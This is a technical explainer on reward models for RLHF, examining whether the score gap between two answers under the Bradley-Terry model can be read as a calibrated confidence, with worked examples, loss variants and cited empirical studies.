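# Reward-Model Score Gaps as a Measure of Confidence

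## Reward models, reward gaps and the kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Developers want the score to be higher for answers that people like better, so they collect comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Training then adjusts the model until the picked answer tends to score higher than the other. The standard use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, also lists best-of-N sampling as a use, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model selects the one with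 the highest score.

The reward gap, which many papers call the margin, is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The size of this gap, how sure the model is, and how many people would agree with it are different things, though some researchers use the margin as their measure of uncertainty. Two replies reproduced in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) help to illustrate the differences. Both answer the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One discusses style and other factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and illustrates disagreement over length. The scores and percentages used with this example below are hypothetical.

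### From choices to a gap

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces it to the problem of estimating players' abilities from games whose outcomes are partly chance. For two answers A and B with rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

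where σ is the logistic function. A simple picture of choice leads to this formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set it out: a person's liking for an answer at the moment of choosing is the answer's reward plus random noise from a fixed distribution (the standard Gumbel), and the person picks whichever answer comes out higher. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, hence σ.

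Training minimises the average of the following loss over n comparisons, with y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A pair contributes 0.13 to the loss if the chosen reply is ahead by 2, 0.69 if the two replies are level, and 2.13 if the chosen reply is behind by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

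The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a model that scores the two necklace replies 7 and 4 makes the same prediction as one that scores them 1 and −2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a reward model's output is not a calibrated probability and needs an extra layer to become one. The argument is sound for a single score but does not apply to the gap, because a constant added to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Any objection to the gap therefore needs a different argument.

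Putting a gap through the logistic function gives a win probability:

| Reward gap | Win probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 |

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The win probability levels off quickly as the gap grows. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only four.

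### Five readings of a large gap

Suppose a reward model scores the 356-word reply 3 points above the 53-word one. Someone might conclude any of the following from that gap.

1. Preference strength: a given person finds the long reply much better, and not just slightly better.
2. Annotator share: about 95% of some stated group of people would choose the long reply.
3. Chance of being right: the long reply very probably is the winner, by whatever label serves as the standard.
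4. Low epistemic uncertainty: the training data held enough relevant comparisons, and more data would hardly move the estimate.
5. Agreement between models: other reward models, trained separately, would also put the long reply about 3 points ahead.

The strength of a preference and the share of people who hold it are the quantities that diverge most easily. If people see two versions of the short reply, one with a spelling mistake, nearly everyone picks the clean one but finds it only a little better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares a case like this with a choice between accurate health information and dangerously wrong medical advice. Both produce choice frequencies near 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Preferences can also all be strong when the share is only 50%, as when half the group badly wants detail and the other half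 badly wants brevity.

*ResponseRank* (2025), however, argues that learned reward differences do carry preference strength, since small differences in value produce mixed choices and large ones produce nearly uniform choices. This works when everyone's choices are equally noisy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) models the case where they are not. If q is the amount of noise for a given prompt, the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ((r_A − r_B)/q). Binary choices therefore determine only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise, so a true difference of 2 with noise 1 gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a true difference of 6 with noise 3.

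Khorasani and colleagues also examined HelpSteer3, an Nvidia preference dataset in which annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time, kept only the cases in which all the remaining annotators (at least two) favoured the same answer, and checked whether the held-out annotator favoured it too. Across 7,165 held-out votes, agreement was 96.35% where the others' average preference was weak and 100% where it was strong. Stated strength and the share of annotators who agree therefore rise together slightly. But keeping only unanimous cases removes most of the disagreement in advance, so the result provides almost no evidence about pairs that divide people.

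The share of people who prefer a reply can differ from the chance that a prediction for it is right, depending on the standard. Say 60% of the group prefers the long necklace reply. A prediction for that reply is right 60% of the time if the standard is the next annotator's choice, but always right if the standard is the majority's choice. Many datasets use majority aggregation, which replaces several annotators' labels with the most common one. A model trained on such labels could properly give the long reply a probability of 0.99, a gap of about 4.6, even though 40% of the group prefers the other reply.

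Epistemic uncertainty is different again, because it depends on how much the model has learned about a kind of question, which the size of the gap doesn't show. A model that has learned from thousands of gift questions on which people split 60 to 40 over length should return a gap of about 0.4, which is small even though the model has plenty of knowledge. If the necklace question is then asked in a language that the training data lacked, the model still returns a score for each reply. Those scores may well differ by 3, because the loss constrains scores only on training pairs and does nothing to shrink the gap elsewhere.

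Reward models can agree on a gap and still be wrong. Five models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to reward length. They would then all put the long reply 3 points ahead, even for a group that likes short replies. Models can also seem to disagree when their gaps are identical. Of the two models above, one scores the replies 7 and 4 and the other 1 and −2, so they differ by 6 points on each reply but both give a gap of 3. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) distrust the spread of single scores across an ensemble (a set of separately trained models) for this reason, since it may reflect real uncertainty or merely different but equivalent solutions. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* use a penalty during training that pulls scores towards zero. Comparing gaps instead of single scores avoids the problem.

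### What lies behind a win probability of 0.5

Small gaps are also hard to interpret. Suppose the two necklace replies score the same. Everyone may be indifferent between them, or half the group may always want the long reply and half always want the short one. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) defines indifference as a person's having a probability of 0.5 of preferring either option. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) proposes that indifference shows up in data because people who cannot decide but must answer sometimes pick at random, though it leaves open whether real people behave this way.

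*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target probability for a pair as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given answer. If p_h is the probability that annotator h prefers that answer, the target is the average of p_h over the group. This average is 0.5 when every annotator is indifferent (every p_h is 0.5), and also when the group is evenly split (half the p_h are 1 and half are 0). If each annotator answers only once, the labels look the same in both cases, however many annotators there are. Asking each person twice would separate the cases, since indifferent annotators would contradict themselves half the time. A "tie" option or a question about strength of preference would also separate them, and MultiPref has both. In what follows, a contested pair is one on which annotators prefer different answers, which excludes pairs that most people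 call a tie.

If everyone is indifferent, either reply will do, but if people are split, either one lets down half of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when labellers differ, the logistic model is no longer only a description of noisy choice but also an assumption about whose preferences count. Fang and colleagues add that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the score gap. Giving each reply a variance as well as a mean does not help by itself. In their Gaussian version, a mean difference of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a win probability of 0.84, as does a mean difference of 3 with a combined standard deviation of 3.

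A model can also return 0.5 because it knows nothing. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) gives the usual terms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and better data or models can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, which remains however much data anyone collects. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition, for a label Y, an input X and model parameters θ:

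$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Take two models. If both give the long necklace reply a win probability of 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but now 0.2025 of it is epistemic. A single reward model cannot show the difference. (The decomposition does not separate indifference from a split, either: both are aleatoric.)

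Methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty use a separate quantity for each. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of a predicted score distribution and epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. Xu and colleagues treat the logit, which corresponds to the reward gap, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only, and estimate epistemic uncertainty from the input's distance to the training data. They send a pair to a stronger, more expensive judge only when epistemic uncertainty is high, reasoning that a better judge can make up for missing knowledge but can do little about a mixed preference.

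### Calibration and ranking

Predictions are calibrated when probabilities match frequencies: of all predictions made at 80%, 80% come true. In symbols, E[Y | p = c] = c for every value c that the prediction p takes. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into M bins, compares the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed frequency there, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size:

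$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}(B_m) - \text{predicted}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs, where the prediction is always that the higher-scoring answer wins.

| Gap in the bin | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.50 (20 right) | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| about 3 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.70 (28 right) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
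| about 5 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.95 (19 right) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.20 because the win probabilities are on average 20 points too high. Larger gaps still go with more correct predictions, which the AUROC measures. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. With correct predictions as the positives and wrong ones as the negatives, the AUROC in the table is 0.70, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Using agreed pairs as the positives and contested pairs as the negatives instead tests whether the gap separates those two kinds of pair, and a good AUROC on one test is not evidence of a good AUROC on the other.

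Ranking can even be perfect while calibration is poor. If 80 of 100 predictions are right, all with a gap of 5, and 20 are wrong, all with a gap of 3, then every right prediction outranks every wrong one and the AUROC is 1. But the wrong predictions each have a win probability of 0.95, so the ECE is about 0.20. Conversely, a score that gives every prediction 0.80 is calibrated on this set but has an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on order, multiplying all gaps by ten doesn't change it but can make the ECE much worse.

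Two cautions apply to reward models in particular. First, when a preference dataset lists the chosen answer first, as is common, the label "first answer wins" is always true and the observed frequency in every bin is 100%. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair in both orders; looking only at the predicted winner, as in the table, is equivalent. Second, calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions. In a set where annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, a model could give 0.75 to the favoured answer on each unanimous pair and to either answer on each split pair. It would be perfectly calibrated against randomly drawn annotators (half of 1 plus half of 0.5 is 0.75), even though the annotator share is not 75% on any pair. Li and colleagues show that a model that matches the true share on every pair is calibrated, but, as this example shows, a calibrated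 model need not match the share on every pair.

### The argument for the gap as confidence

The case for treating a reward gap as a stand-in for confidence needs four premises.

1. The loss makes the gap a log-odds.
2. Training recovers those log-odds.
3. They hold on new inputs.
4. A high win probability means little disagreement and little doubt.

The premise about the loss is mathematically true. Suppose a fraction p of the choices on a pair go to the long reply, and let Δ be the gap. The expected loss is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore smallest when σ(Δ) = p, or equivalently when Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). If 95% of the choices go to the long reply, this gap is about 2.9.

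Training may not produce gaps that match these frequencies. Estimating a frequency takes repeated comparisons, but Khorasani and colleagues count only one distinct pair of answers for 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts they train on, so the model has to pool across similar prompts. With a single label per pair, the loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, which is one reason the scale of the gaps can drift. Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. If 73% prefer the long necklace reply to a medium one, and 73% prefer the medium one to the short one, each gap is 1. The gap between the long and short replies must then be 2, which predicts that 88% will prefer the long one. If the real figure is also 73%, the model cannot fit all three.

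Recalibration, which fits a simple map from gaps to probabilities on held-out data, can partly correct this. *WildReward* (2026) uses the score margin as a confidence proxy after Platt scaling, which replaces σ(gap) with σ(a × gap + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark, RM-Bench Normal, and reports an ECE under 3% on the other half. This is good evidence that gaps can yield well-calibrated probabilities of being right on data similar to that used for the fit. It doesn't test the premise about new inputs, because both halves come from the same benchmark. A distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, could make a and b inaccurate too.

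The last premise combines two claims, one about disagreement and one about doubt. "Little disagreement" follows if the win probability is the share of annotators who prefer the response, since a share of 95% means only 5% disagree. It does not follow if the labels were majority votes, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models give contested pairs gaps much like those of agreed ones. "Little doubt" does not follow in either case, because a win probability of 0.95 gives a gap of about 3 whether it is based on ten thousand similar comparisons or none.

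## What training fixes about the size of a reward gap

If many people have voted on a pair, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of their votes. But reward models rarely train on such pairs. How close their gaps come to the log-odds depends on how developers combine the labels, how long they train and which variant of the loss they use.

### One pair, ten votes

Suppose ten people compare the two necklace replies and seven choose the long one. With q for that share and Δ for the gap in favour of the long reply, the slope of the average loss is σ(Δ) − q, as before, and the best gap is

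$$\Delta^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The slope of the loss curve always increases with Δ, so the curve has no other minimum. Each vote for the long reply pulls the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), and each vote for the short one pulls it down with a force of σ(Δ). At a gap of 0.85, the seven upward pulls of 0.3 balance the three downward pulls of 0.7. The loss is 0.61 at this optimum, 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.95 at a gap of 3, so overconfidence raises the loss more than caution does in this example.

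These log-odds describe the annotators' votes, including the effects of any habits that influenced them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who notice only part of the difference between two answers and otherwise rely on a default, such as a preference for concise replies. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a default exactly, so the fitted reward includes it, even where it reverses the ranking that careful deliberation would give.

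The paper also states that one score per answer can match the log-odds of every pair if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The earlier example of three necklace replies, with a 73% preference on each pair, fails this condition because 1 + 1 − 1 is not 0. With equally many votes on each pair, the best fit puts the medium reply's score 0.68 from each of the others, and the long and short replies' scores 1.36 apart. These gaps correspond to preferences of 66% and 80%, so no pair has the right gap even though the loss is at its minimum.

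### Majority votes and single votes

Majority aggregation turns the 7 to 3 split into a unanimous label, so q becomes 1 and the pair has the same target as one that split 10 to 0. The slope of the loss becomes σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so a larger gap always gives a smaller loss and no finite gap is optimal. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The slope approaches zero as the gap grows, and if training could move the gap directly in small steps, each further point would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The final gap therefore depends on when training stops.

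A pair with a single label is in the same position, since its one vote is unanimous. Single labels are the norm in reward modelling. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with the chatbot arena, a public ranking of language models, where 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons between them and each took part in over 26,000 on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison, so N answers have only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N.

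A reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters instead of estimating each one separately, so similar pairs tend to get similar gaps. Suppose there are 1,000 gift questions, each with a long and a short reply and one label from a different person, and 700 of the labels favour the long reply. If the model finds no difference between the questions that predicts the label, it has to give them all roughly the same gap. The total loss is then the same as for 1,000 votes on a single pair, so the optimal gap is again 0.85, which corresponds to the 70% preference even though each pair has only one label.

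This works only while the model treats the questions alike. A large network trained on the data for enough passes can pick up accidental features of the 300 dissenting pairs and fit each pair individually. The gaps then grow as they would for a single pair. Keeping training brief helps prevent this.

Sun and colleagues give it theoretical support. They prove that a neural network trained on single labels can approach the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons n grows. The proof assumes that the true probabilities vary smoothly with the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a prompt and its answer), that the network meets certain conditions on its form, and that training gets close to the lowest attainable loss. Logarithmic factors aside, the error bound shrinks in proportion to

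$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where β measures smoothness, α is a further regularity constant and d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. With β = 2, α = 0 and d = 98, ten times as much data lowers the bound by under 5%, and language models commonly use embeddings with thousands of dimensions. Real models may do much better than a worst-case bound, but the theorem gives little reassurance about a dataset of ordinary size.

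Sun and colleagues show that dividing an error in the predicted probability p by p(1 − p) gives the approximate error in the reward gap. An error of 0.01 therefore shifts the gap by about 0.05 when p is 0.7, by 0.2 when p is 0.95 and by 1 when p is 0.99. Training determines small gaps much more precisely than large ones, yet people are tempted to read large gaps as confidence. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between answers with relatively similar rewards.

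Pooling cannot undo majority aggregation. Suppose 70% of a population prefers the long reply to every gift question, and several people drawn at random vote on each question before the dataset keeps only the majority's choice. A model that pools across questions then learns how often the *majority* favours the long reply:

| Votes per question | Majorities for the long reply | Best pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
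| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.21 |

Every row has the same people with the same preferences. A developer who pays for more votes per question and aggregates them gets larger gaps, but those gaps are worse estimates of the annotator share.

### Scores from different prompts

Adding one constant to every score changes nothing, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) also notes. Reward models have more freedom than that, because the two answers in a comparison nearly always belong to the same prompt. One could add 5 to the score of every answer about necklaces and subtract 20 from every answer about tax law without altering a single gap that the loss depends on. *Poolwise* (2026) writes the change as

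$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

where c can be any function of the prompt, and shows that the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt are identical for r and r′.

Scores therefore can't be compared across prompts. If a necklace reply scores 7 and a tax reply scores 4, this doesn't show that the necklace reply is better or that the model is more confident in it. *Poolwise* shows that, depending on the choice of c, differences between prompts can account for anywhere from none to almost all of the variance in scores. A rule such as "accept any answer that scores above 3" depends on constants that the training data does not determine, and so does any comparison of raw scores between members of an ensemble.

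Other kinds of data would fix the constants. A model trained to predict numerical ratings is penalized when its average score for a prompt differs from the average rating. Comparisons between answers to *different* prompts would also fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried such comparisons to get more varied pairs rather than to fix the constants, and used other reward models in place of human annotators. The resulting models selected better answers than models trained on same-prompt pairs, mainly where the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality.

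The classical theory requires even more. *ResponseRank* notes that the scores of a fixed set of items are identifiable up to one constant when the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Two answers with a single label between them can't meet this condition, because the loser has no win. Any relation between their scores and those of other answers comes from the reward model's shared parameters.

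### The scale of the gaps

When the votes on a pair are mixed, the loss fixes the scale of the reward gap. If seven out of ten votes favor one response, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85. The unit is partly a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a noise scale of 1 among the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model, and a scale of 2 would double the gap for the same votes.

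When a model learns a variance for each answer, even this unit is no longer fixed, because means and standard deviations can grow together, as the Gaussian example showed. Fang and colleagues fix the unit again with two "anchors", estimates of the probability that an answer's value exceeds each of two set levels. Together, these probabilities determine the answer's mean and standard deviation.

Even with the noise fixed, the scale can run away. Once a model scores every chosen answer above its rejected partner, multiplying all rewards by a constant above 1 lowers the loss on every pair. Here are three correctly ordered pairs:

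| Multiplier | Gaps | Win probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.62, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.73, 0.88, 0.98 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 5, 10, 20 | 0.993, 0.99995, 1.000 | 0.002 |

Accuracy is 100% in every row, and the gaps keep their order. One misordered pair is enough to stop the gaps from growing. With a fourth pair whose gap is −1, the best multiplier is about 0.96, because the loss on a misordered pair rises almost in proportion to the size of its gap. So the data determine the scale only while the model gets some training pairs wrong. Once it gets them all right, the scale depends on the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the regularisation (penalties on large values).

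Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove a version of this for ordinal labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". In their model, learned thresholds divide the number line into one interval per label, and a pair's gap should fall in the interval for its label. They consider two losses, the negative log-likelihood of the observed labels and a sum of penalties for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. By their Theorem 3.1, if some rewards r and thresholds ζ put every training pair in its correct interval, then multiplying both by any c > 1 gives a strictly lower loss. The loss tends to zero as c grows, so no finite solution is optimal.

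Plain Bradley-Terry is the case with two labels and a single threshold fixed at zero. Multiplying by c leaves that threshold at zero, so only the rewards grow, and the condition reduces to every chosen answer outscoring the rejected one. The ordinal condition is harder to meet because the gap on a "slightly better" pair must be neither too small nor too large. Scaling is also less harmful in the ordinal case because the thresholds grow along with the gaps, so each pair keeps its predicted label while the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

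Afsharrad and colleagues limit the growth of rewards and thresholds with a penalty on the squared thresholds. When they trained a Llama model on HelpSteer3 without the penalty, both kept growing throughout. With the penalty, held-out chosen answers settled at scores of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones at about −1 to −2. The penalty does not guarantee that gaps stop growing in the likelihood version, because the outermost interval has no upper edge, so a larger gap on a "significantly better" pair lowers the loss even when the thresholds are fixed.

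A developer using plain Bradley-Terry could penalise the scores directly by adding λ(r_A² + r_B²) to the loss. For a single pair with a unanimous label, the gap that minimises the loss is then 5.2 if λ is 0.001, 3.4 if it is 0.01 and 1.6 if it is 0.1. The corresponding win probabilities are 99.5%, 97% and 84%.

### Where extreme scores come from

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the source of the growth inside the network. A reward model computes its score from a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that the language model produces for the prompt and answer, and a weight vector w:

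$$\Delta = w^{\top}\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big)$$

The gap can grow because w gets longer, because the two hidden states move apart, or because their difference lines up better with w. Across several Llama and Qwen models, the length of w stayed near its starting value of 1. The distance between the hidden states kept growing in the two models for which it was plotted, and its distribution developed a long tail of very large values.

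Hong and colleagues argue that this spread causes what they call over-optimisation, in which accuracy keeps rising on data like the training set but stalls or falls on other data. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges and compared its rankings with those of one plain Bradley-Terry model. The correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar language models, and fell to 0.587 when unfamiliar language models wrote the answers.

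The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared average of all scores in a training batch. It reduced the spread of the hidden states and improved agreement with ArmoRM, both on familiar data and on new prompts and answers. Results on RM-Bench were mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy was nearly unchanged (70.1% and 70.0%).

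The reason the penalty works is less clear than Hong and colleagues suggest. Scores of +10 and −10 average zero, so they incur no penalty even though their gap is 20. The paper gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, which would restrain extreme values, but this gradient does not follow from the penalty as defined. The correct gradient pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. This limits how far the scores can shift together but does not directly change the gaps between them. The improvements may well be real, but they are in ranking and are not evidence that the gaps became better probabilities.

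One of the tested alternatives, the hinge loss max(0, m − Δ), limits gaps directly by no longer widening them once they reach a set value m. It sometimes beat plain Bradley-Terry on answers from unfamiliar models. However, the gap no longer reflects the share of votes, because the loss is lowest at a gap of exactly m whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the long reply.

### Losses that use preference strength

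Many datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, and developers have changed the loss to make use of it. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three such changes. For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

$$-\ln\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

One setting used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". The developers of HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to strength. Apple's researchers turned strength into a soft label, a target probability p:

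$$-p\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Typical targets would be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

The soft-label loss has the same form as the loss for ten votes, with p in place of q. The best gaps are therefore 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They are finite even for a pair with one label, which solves the problem of runaway scale. But the developers picked 0.95 without counting votes, so a gap of 2.94 means that the label was probably "significantly better", not that 95% of people agree.

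Margins distort the gap in a different way. Say seven of ten annotators choose the long reply, and every label carries a margin of m. The upward and downward pulls balance when

$$q\,\sigma(m-\Delta) = (1-q)\,\sigma(m+\Delta)$$

Writing x for e^Δ turns this into a quadratic equation:

$$(1-q)x^2 - (2q-1)e^m x - q = 0$$

For q = 0.7 and m = 1, the positive solution is x = 4.18, which gives a gap of about 1.43, compared with 0.85 under plain Bradley-Terry. The logistic function converts a gap of 1.43 to 81%, although the actual share is 70%. With a margin of 2 the result is 91%, and with a margin of 3 it is 96%. An even split still gives a gap of 0. Unanimous labels still have no finite optimum, and the margin only keeps the gradient large until the gap has passed m.

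If every label had the same margin, one could solve the equation for q. In practice the margin varies with the label, so the gap depends on both how many people are on each side and how strongly they feel. The table below shows the best gap for two groups that both split 7 to 3 in favour of the long reply, with win probabilities in brackets.

| Loss | Seven "slightly", three "significantly" | Seven "significantly", three "slightly" |
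|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.85 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.70) |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.31 (0.79) | 3.31 (0.96) |
| Scaling by 1 and 3 | −0.25 (0.44) | 1.95 (0.88) |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.16 (0.54) | 1.05 (0.74) |

Loss scaling counts three strong votes as nine, so they outweigh seven weak ones and the short reply gets the higher score. A developer might want this result, since it spares the minority a reply they strongly dislike. But the gap from such a model does not measure the share of annotators who prefer a reply, and recalibration based only on the gap cannot distinguish the two columns from cases with other shares.

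Margins can also carry information that plain choices lack. Khorasani and colleagues show that margins of known size can reveal how noisy people's choices are, provided that no set of scores for the answers reproduces all the margins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. Adding the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves a margin of 1 to measure the noise against. If the margin between A and C were 2, the result would be 0, and there would be nothing to measure the noise against. A single comparison between two different answers is never enough, and most HelpSteer3 prompts have only one.

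The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues needs no hand-picked margins, but converting its gap into the share of people who prefer each reply still requires the thresholds. With thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 around the "about equal" label, a gap of 1 means that 62% prefer the long reply, 18% prefer the short one and 20% call it a tie. The logistic function of the gap is 73%, which matches neither the 62% of all people who prefer the long reply nor the 77% among those with a preference.

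### When the right order is enough

A developer who only wants to pick the best answer can ignore most of these problems. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to predict choice probabilities accurately, as long as it puts answers in the right order. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is enough, because best-of-N sampling picks the same answer under all of them. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict from each answer alone whether it had won its comparison, and used each classifier's logit as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, these classifiers generally selected better answers than Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

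Reinforcement learning is more sensitive than best-of-N to the scale of the rewards. It usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a reward model whose scale has drifted upwards lets the language model move further. Retuning β can correct for a constant factor, but not for a transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

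The correct order of answers is not enough for reading a gap as confidence, either. Suppose one model scores the short, medium and long necklace replies 0, 1 and 3, and another scores them 0, 5 and 6. They rank the replies identically. Yet the first has its larger gap between the medium and long replies, and the second between the short and medium ones, so they disagree about which prediction is the more confident. (Multiplying all scores by a constant never causes this.)

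The order of the gaps is what matters for confidence. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better of two answers more often as the true difference in reward grows, but they don't assume that this rate follows a logistic curve. If a trained model's gaps are in the same order as the true differences, its predictions will be more accurate on average when the gaps are larger, even if every win probability is wrong. The loss does not guarantee that the order will hold on new data, so this has to be measured.

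## Whether larger gaps go with more accurate predictions

If the gap can be read as confidence, developers get a measure of confidence without extra computation, since a reward model has to score both answers anyway. Researchers usually check whether larger gaps go with more accurate predictions by taking comparisons the model did not train on, grouping them by the size of the gap, and counting how often the higher-scoring answer is the right one. In the studies below, accuracy rises with the gap, but the accuracy at a given gap size can differ quite a lot from one model or dataset to the next.

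### Raw gaps on held-out choices

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, reported an early check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two replies. For a second dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, typically for one epoch. They held out 35% of the comparisons, instead of their usual 5%, to get good statistics on calibration.

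They then plotted accuracy against the gap Δ, alongside the curve for the win probability, 1/(1 + e^−Δ). They did not fit a map from gaps to probabilities, so a model counted as calibrated at a gap of 2 only if it was right 88% of the time. Models trained only on the helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both datasets were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than their gaps implied.

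This is the most direct support for reading the gap as a probability, and Bai and colleagues rely on it to treat reward scores, win rates and Elo ratings (the scale used in chess) as interchangeable. One point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. That figure, 400/ln 10, follows from the two logistic formulas. They also infer that if reinforcement learning reliably raises a language model's score by some amount, people like their crowdworkers will prefer the new replies at a predictable rate. They limit this inference to the range of scores they had checked.

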